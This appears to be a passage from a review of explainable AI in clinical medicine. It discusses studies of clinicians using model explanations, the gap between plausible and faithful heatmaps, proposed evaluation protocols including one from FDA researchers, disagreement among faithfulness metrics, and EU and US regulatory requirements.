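In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, and the researchers compared their choices with those of an expert panel. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10 across the same three conditions.

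For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each patient characteristic came with the wrong contribution to the dose. The benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or turned into a loss, especially for clinicians with one to three years of experience.

The less experienced clinicians had also gained the most from the proper explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit. Less experienced clinicians may therefore be both the most likely to benefit from an explanation and the easiest to mislead.

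### Why a useful explanation may still be false

The insulin study shows that the content of explanations can affect doctors' decisions, but it does not show that the proper explanations were faithful to the model. In fact, He and colleagues had adjusted them to agree with medical knowledge. For example, one patient's insulin dose before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3 the previous day, and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this combination a negative effect on the recommended dose. The experts considered that medically wrong, so the researchers added a constraint to the explanation method, which made the effect positive.

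The constraint changed the explanation but not the dosing network. If the network really had lowered the dose in response to the combination, the new explanation hid a fault that the original had revealed. After all the adjustments, the overlap between the explanations' top ten items and the features that experts considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The explanations became more plausible, and a reminder of sound medical reasons may well help a doctor choose better doses, whether or not the network used those reasons.

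A false explanation can produce better decisions than a true one. For example, a pneumonia classifier might rely entirely on a hospital's metal token and be right about 80 of the 100 X-rays it flags. A physician accepts a flag if the heatmap highlights the lung and rejects it otherwise. A faithful map always highlights the token, so the physician rejects every flag and is right about 20 patients. A false map that always highlights the lung leads the physician to accept every flag and be right about 80. If the classifier were right about only 20 of the 100, these results would be reversed. The faithfulness of each map is the same in both cases, so the comparison measures how often the classifier is right and how the physician reacts to the maps.

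If shuffled explanations work as well as real ones, the benefit does not depend on what the explanations contain. If the real ones work better, they hold something useful, but the comparison does not show whether this is medical knowledge or a hint about when the model is right.

Evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model has to come from the model itself. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested a classifier for diabetic eye disease that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, saw boxes around the patches that contributed most. We know these patches contributed to the score because the classifier calculates it by adding up their evidence, and we would know this even if the boxes had made the ophthalmologists worse at screening.

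### Can an explanation reassure a doctor about one patient?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations produced after the fact cannot give assurance that a model is right about an individual patient. One reason is that these explanations only approximate the model. Another is that even a perfect explanation of how a model reached its output would not show that the output is true. For example, a faithful heatmap may show that a network relied on a pale patch in the lung to diagnose pneumonia, but the patch could still be a tumour.

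*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the fullest reply. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning, but they deny that this makes them useless. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and medicine relies on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when heatmaps accompanied the AI's output. Radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

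They also argue that explanations can help users predict how a model will respond to a change in the patient's data. Some methods may help, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at this.

Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a weakness in the comparison with human experts. They imagine a manager who rejects an upgrade, citing lack of money, because he is worried about losing influence. Lack of money is a good reason, but finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, a model's explanation may list a raised troponin when the model relied on the patient's sex. A doctor who repeats the test and gets a normal result would expect the predicted risk to fall, but it may not.

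To keep users from trusting the AI too much, Hatherley and colleagues recommend making them form their own judgement first or wait 30 seconds before they see its recommendation. Ud Din and colleagues' review offers some support for changing how the advice is presented. The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit both used designs meant to prevent uncritical acceptance, such as giving the clinician contrasting explanations.

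These replies make a reasonable case that explanations can raise accuracy on average, but Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is about individual patients. Hatherley and colleagues answer that no explanation can prove a conclusion true, and propose combining explanations with information about how developers built the system and how reliable it is. Confidence scores can't establish whether an individual flag is correct either. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered this to 50.3%, and keeping only the most confident half lowered it to 42.1%.

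## Surveys of practice and proposed evaluation protocols

Most of the tests described so far come from researchers who study explanation methods. Researchers who build a clinical model and attach explanations to it seldom run these tests.

### How often clinical studies test their explanations

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of models for X-rays, scans and photographs of the teeth and jaws. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. The table shows how the studies evaluated their explanations.

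| Type of evaluation | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative assessment | 27 | 44.3% |
| Review by experts or clinicians | 12 | 19.7% |
| Quantitative evaluation | 8 | 13.1% |
| Comparison with annotated regions | 6 | 9.8% |
| Other (feature importance, usability, ablation, questionnaire) | 8 | 13.1% |

The eight quantitative evaluations measured properties such as the spread of attribution over the image, which does not show whether the model used the highlighted areas. Al-Hammad and colleagues found no study that tested faithfulness. Of the 61 studies, 56 checked, mostly by eye, whether the explanation pointed to a sensible part of the anatomy. Only one study measured clinicians' trust in the explanations, and two tested the model on data from another institution.

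The count of zero may depend on the definition of faithfulness. Two of the studies used ablation, removing part of the input or the model and measuring the effect. A looser definition might count them if they removed what the explanation highlighted.

Broader reviews describe similar gaps. Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, list the lack of standardised evaluation frameworks as a key challenge for explanations in healthcare. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* covers 193 studies, of which 104 relied mainly on expert feedback. Another 10 used performance metrics or comparisons between models, but most of these metrics measured the quality of the predictions. A classifier's AUC, for example, does not depend on the heatmap used to explain its predictions.

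The problem extends beyond images to speech. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* found five studies with a formal technical evaluation of the explanations, and only one of these measured faithfulness.

Tests with people are also rare in the wider literature on explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched for papers with keywords suggesting that people had taken part. Of the 237 relevant papers, 54% reported a human evaluation. These made up about 0.7% of all papers on explainable AI. The dental review found a much higher share. In 16 of its 61 studies, readers assessed cases or model outputs, but these studies did not necessarily measure what the explanations contributed.

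### A protocol from researchers at the FDA

In January 2026, Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the final version of their protocol for explanations in medical imaging. It has four criteria, which they test in this order:

1. Consistency: similar images get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation matches what a human expert would mark.
3. Fidelity: the explanation matches how the model reached its output.
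4. Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians do a task better or faster.

The results go on a scorecard, which also describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures, and how the developers validated it.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They trained a network to detect lesions with a 7 mm radius, then tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two heatmap methods. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern in the network's feature maps. Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network and measures how much each removal changes the prediction.

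To test consistency, Lago and colleagues lowered the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. Repeating mammograms on real patients at several doses would be unethical. The heatmaps changed noticeably although the detector's accuracy stayed stable, which they interpret as inconsistency in the explanation methods. However, a detector can keep the same average accuracy while relying on different parts of the image, and a faithful heatmap would then have to change.

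Ablation-CAM did better than Eigen-CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The clearest evidence on fidelity was that masking the area each heatmap highlighted most reduced the detector's accuracy for Ablation-CAM but not for Eigen-CAM. This test is somewhat biased towards Ablation-CAM, which also works by removal, and Lago and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can fall for reasons other than a change in the model's reasoning.

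One of their examples is harder to accept. When they masked the most highlighted area of a mammogram, the heatmap changed a lot but the prediction stayed the same. They present the heatmap's change as a sign of higher fidelity, but in an ordinary removal test, the unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap.

Lago and colleagues set no pass marks in their protocol. They leave developers to define and justify thresholds for each application, since one product may need high consistency and another high fidelity. They also state that the article does not represent the FDA's views or policy.

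### Plausibility before fidelity

Lago and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this information has low plausibility but high fidelity. They conclude that researchers should evaluate the two properties independently, but their protocol tests plausibility first and describes methods as passing or failing each stage. If testing stops after a failure, researchers who follow the protocol will not measure this explanation's fidelity.

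| Fidelity | Plausibility | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model relies on what experts would expect |
| High | Low | The model relies on a shortcut, or on a sign that experts do not know |
| Low | High | The explanation looks right but misdescribes the model |
| Low | Low | The explanation reveals little about the model |

If an explanation has to pass both tests, their order does not affect which explanations pass, but it does affect what researchers learn from the failures. If they stop after a low plausibility score, they cannot tell whether the model is flawed or the explanation is bad, and a safety reviewer most needs to know about a flawed model. Because usefulness is tested last, clinicians would not see the explanation, although it might have led them to distrust the prediction.

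Lago and colleagues chose their order partly because the first three criteria need only existing data, while usefulness requires a study with clinicians. This justifies leaving usefulness until last, but not putting plausibility before fidelity. With real patients, a plausibility score usually requires expert annotations, which a removal test of fidelity does not need.

The order is easier to defend when researchers are choosing an explanation method using a model they already know to be sound. With synthetic mammograms, they can generate images of the same breast with and without a lesion and check that the detector responds to the lesion. But a manufacturer would complete the scorecard for its own product, and a reviewer wants to know, among other things, whether that product's reasoning is sound. It would be safer to report both scores for every explanation and to treat high fidelity with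 low plausibility as a reason to investigate the model.

### Starting from the user's question

Haufe and colleagues propose a process that begins before anyone has chosen an explanation method:

1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal requirement.
3. Design a method to meet it.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method does so.
5. Test the method on data for which the correct explanation is known.
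6. Improve secondary qualities, such as robustness and agreement with human knowledge.

The first two criteria in the FDA researchers' protocol, consistency and plausibility, therefore belong to the last step here. Haufe and colleagues would also not accept a good result on a removal test as proof that an explanation is correct, because methods that give importance to suppressor variables can score well on such tests, as in the blood pressure example.

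An early mathematical analysis can show that the available data cannot answer the question. Haufe and colleagues cite the example of Karimi and others, who studied how to find the smallest intervention that would change a model's output. Karimi's team defined the problem formally and showed that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of the causal relations behind the data, which observational records do not provide. They then developed methods that need only partial knowledge. A hospital that wanted to use explanations of a mortality model to choose treatments would face the same lack of causal knowledge, even if the explanations were consistent and plausible.

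One weakness of the process is that no proof can establish that a formal requirement captures what a physician meant, so Haufe and colleagues recommend that interdisciplinary teams agree on the requirement. They also accept that benchmarks with known explanations cannot cover every real situation. They give examples of individual steps but do not take a clinical product through all six steps. The FDA researchers' scorecard is closer to being usable by a hospital that needs to test the heatmaps from a classifier it has already bought.

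### Whether the tests agree with each other

A protocol that requires fidelity must also specify how to measure it, and different tests can give opposite results. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compared three explanation methods for a network that classified handwritten digits. The plain gradient ranked first on one faithfulness test and last on another.

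MetaQuantus is a tool that measures how reliable tests of explanations are. It makes slight changes to the images or the model's weights, which should hardly affect a test's scores and rankings, and then severe changes, which should affect them clearly. It then rates the test's reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. On ImageNet photographs, pixel-flipping, a removal test that hides pixels in order of importance, scored 0.698. Another faithfulness test, Faithfulness Correlation, scored 0.480. The weight-randomisation test scored 0.697 and the pointing game 0.537.

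The pointing game did badly because severe changes hardly affected its score. Even a scattered heatmap is likely to hit a large outlined object, as with enlarged hearts on chest X-rays.

MetaQuantus measures a test's reliability, not its validity. A test can respond to noise and disruption as it should and still measure the wrong property. Hedström and colleagues argue that without a known correct explanation, nobody can determine whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

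In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods, using data that included retinal scans and three-dimensional medical images. They checked whether metrics for the same property, such as faithfulness, agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. For images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including occlusion and DeepLIFT. Overall disagreement was similar across datasets and network designs, so a hospital is unlikely to avoid the problem by testing on its own images.

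Agreement between metrics does not prove that they are right. Klein and colleagues' three metrics for the complexity of a heatmap agreed almost completely, but they gave higher complexity scores to Grad-CAM and similar maps than to maps that looked much noisier. All three treat each pixel separately, so they do not account for whether the highlighted pixels form a compact region.

*DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. A developer could therefore report several metrics that agree but provide little more evidence than one alone, or choose the metric that favours its product.

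Some of this disagreement would remain even if every test were perfectly reliable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses two measures for explanations that select a few features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed, so higher is better.

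For example, suppose a sepsis model predicts a 90% risk for patients with both fever and low blood pressure. For other patients, it predicts 60% if lactate is raised and 10% if it is not. A patient has all three signs, and two explanations each name one of them.

| Explanation | Risk with only this sign | Sufficiency | Risk without this sign | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate | 60% | 0.30 | 90% | 0.00 |
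| Fever | 10% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.30 |

Sufficiency ranks lactate above fever and comprehensiveness ranks fever above lactate, even though we know exactly how the model works. Lactate alone supports a high prediction better than fever alone does, but removing fever changes this patient's prediction more. A physician who suspects that the thermometer was faulty needs to know how much the prediction depends on fever.

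Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can give opposite rankings. Infidelity measures how poorly the attributions predict the model's response to a range of input changes. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incomplete as a requirement unless it specifies which input changes matter and what the explanation should convey about them. This supports Haufe and colleagues' advice to begin with the user's question. It also makes a fidelity score on a scorecard hard to interpret unless the developer justifies the choice of test.

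### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, a rule Haufe and colleagues quote from the 2021 proposal, but it does not specify a test of faithfulness. One could argue that the rule implies faithfulness, because a false explanation does not enable anyone to interpret an output. A manufacturer could reply that clear instructions and accuracy figures satisfy the rule.

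As of December 2026, this rule is law but does not yet apply. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a 2026 amendment moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for a second high-risk group. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the second group covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, including many medical devices. The duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI has applied since August 2026, but it does not require explaining a prediction.

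In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The Act provides no way to check that the basis shown to the clinician is the one the model used. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles, which include communicating a device's logic "when available" but also set no test of faithfulness.

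American consumer credit law is stricter about reasons, requiring a lender that refuses a loan to state the principal ones. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the rules and their purpose require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. But this duty does not settle how to measure faithfulness. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open.
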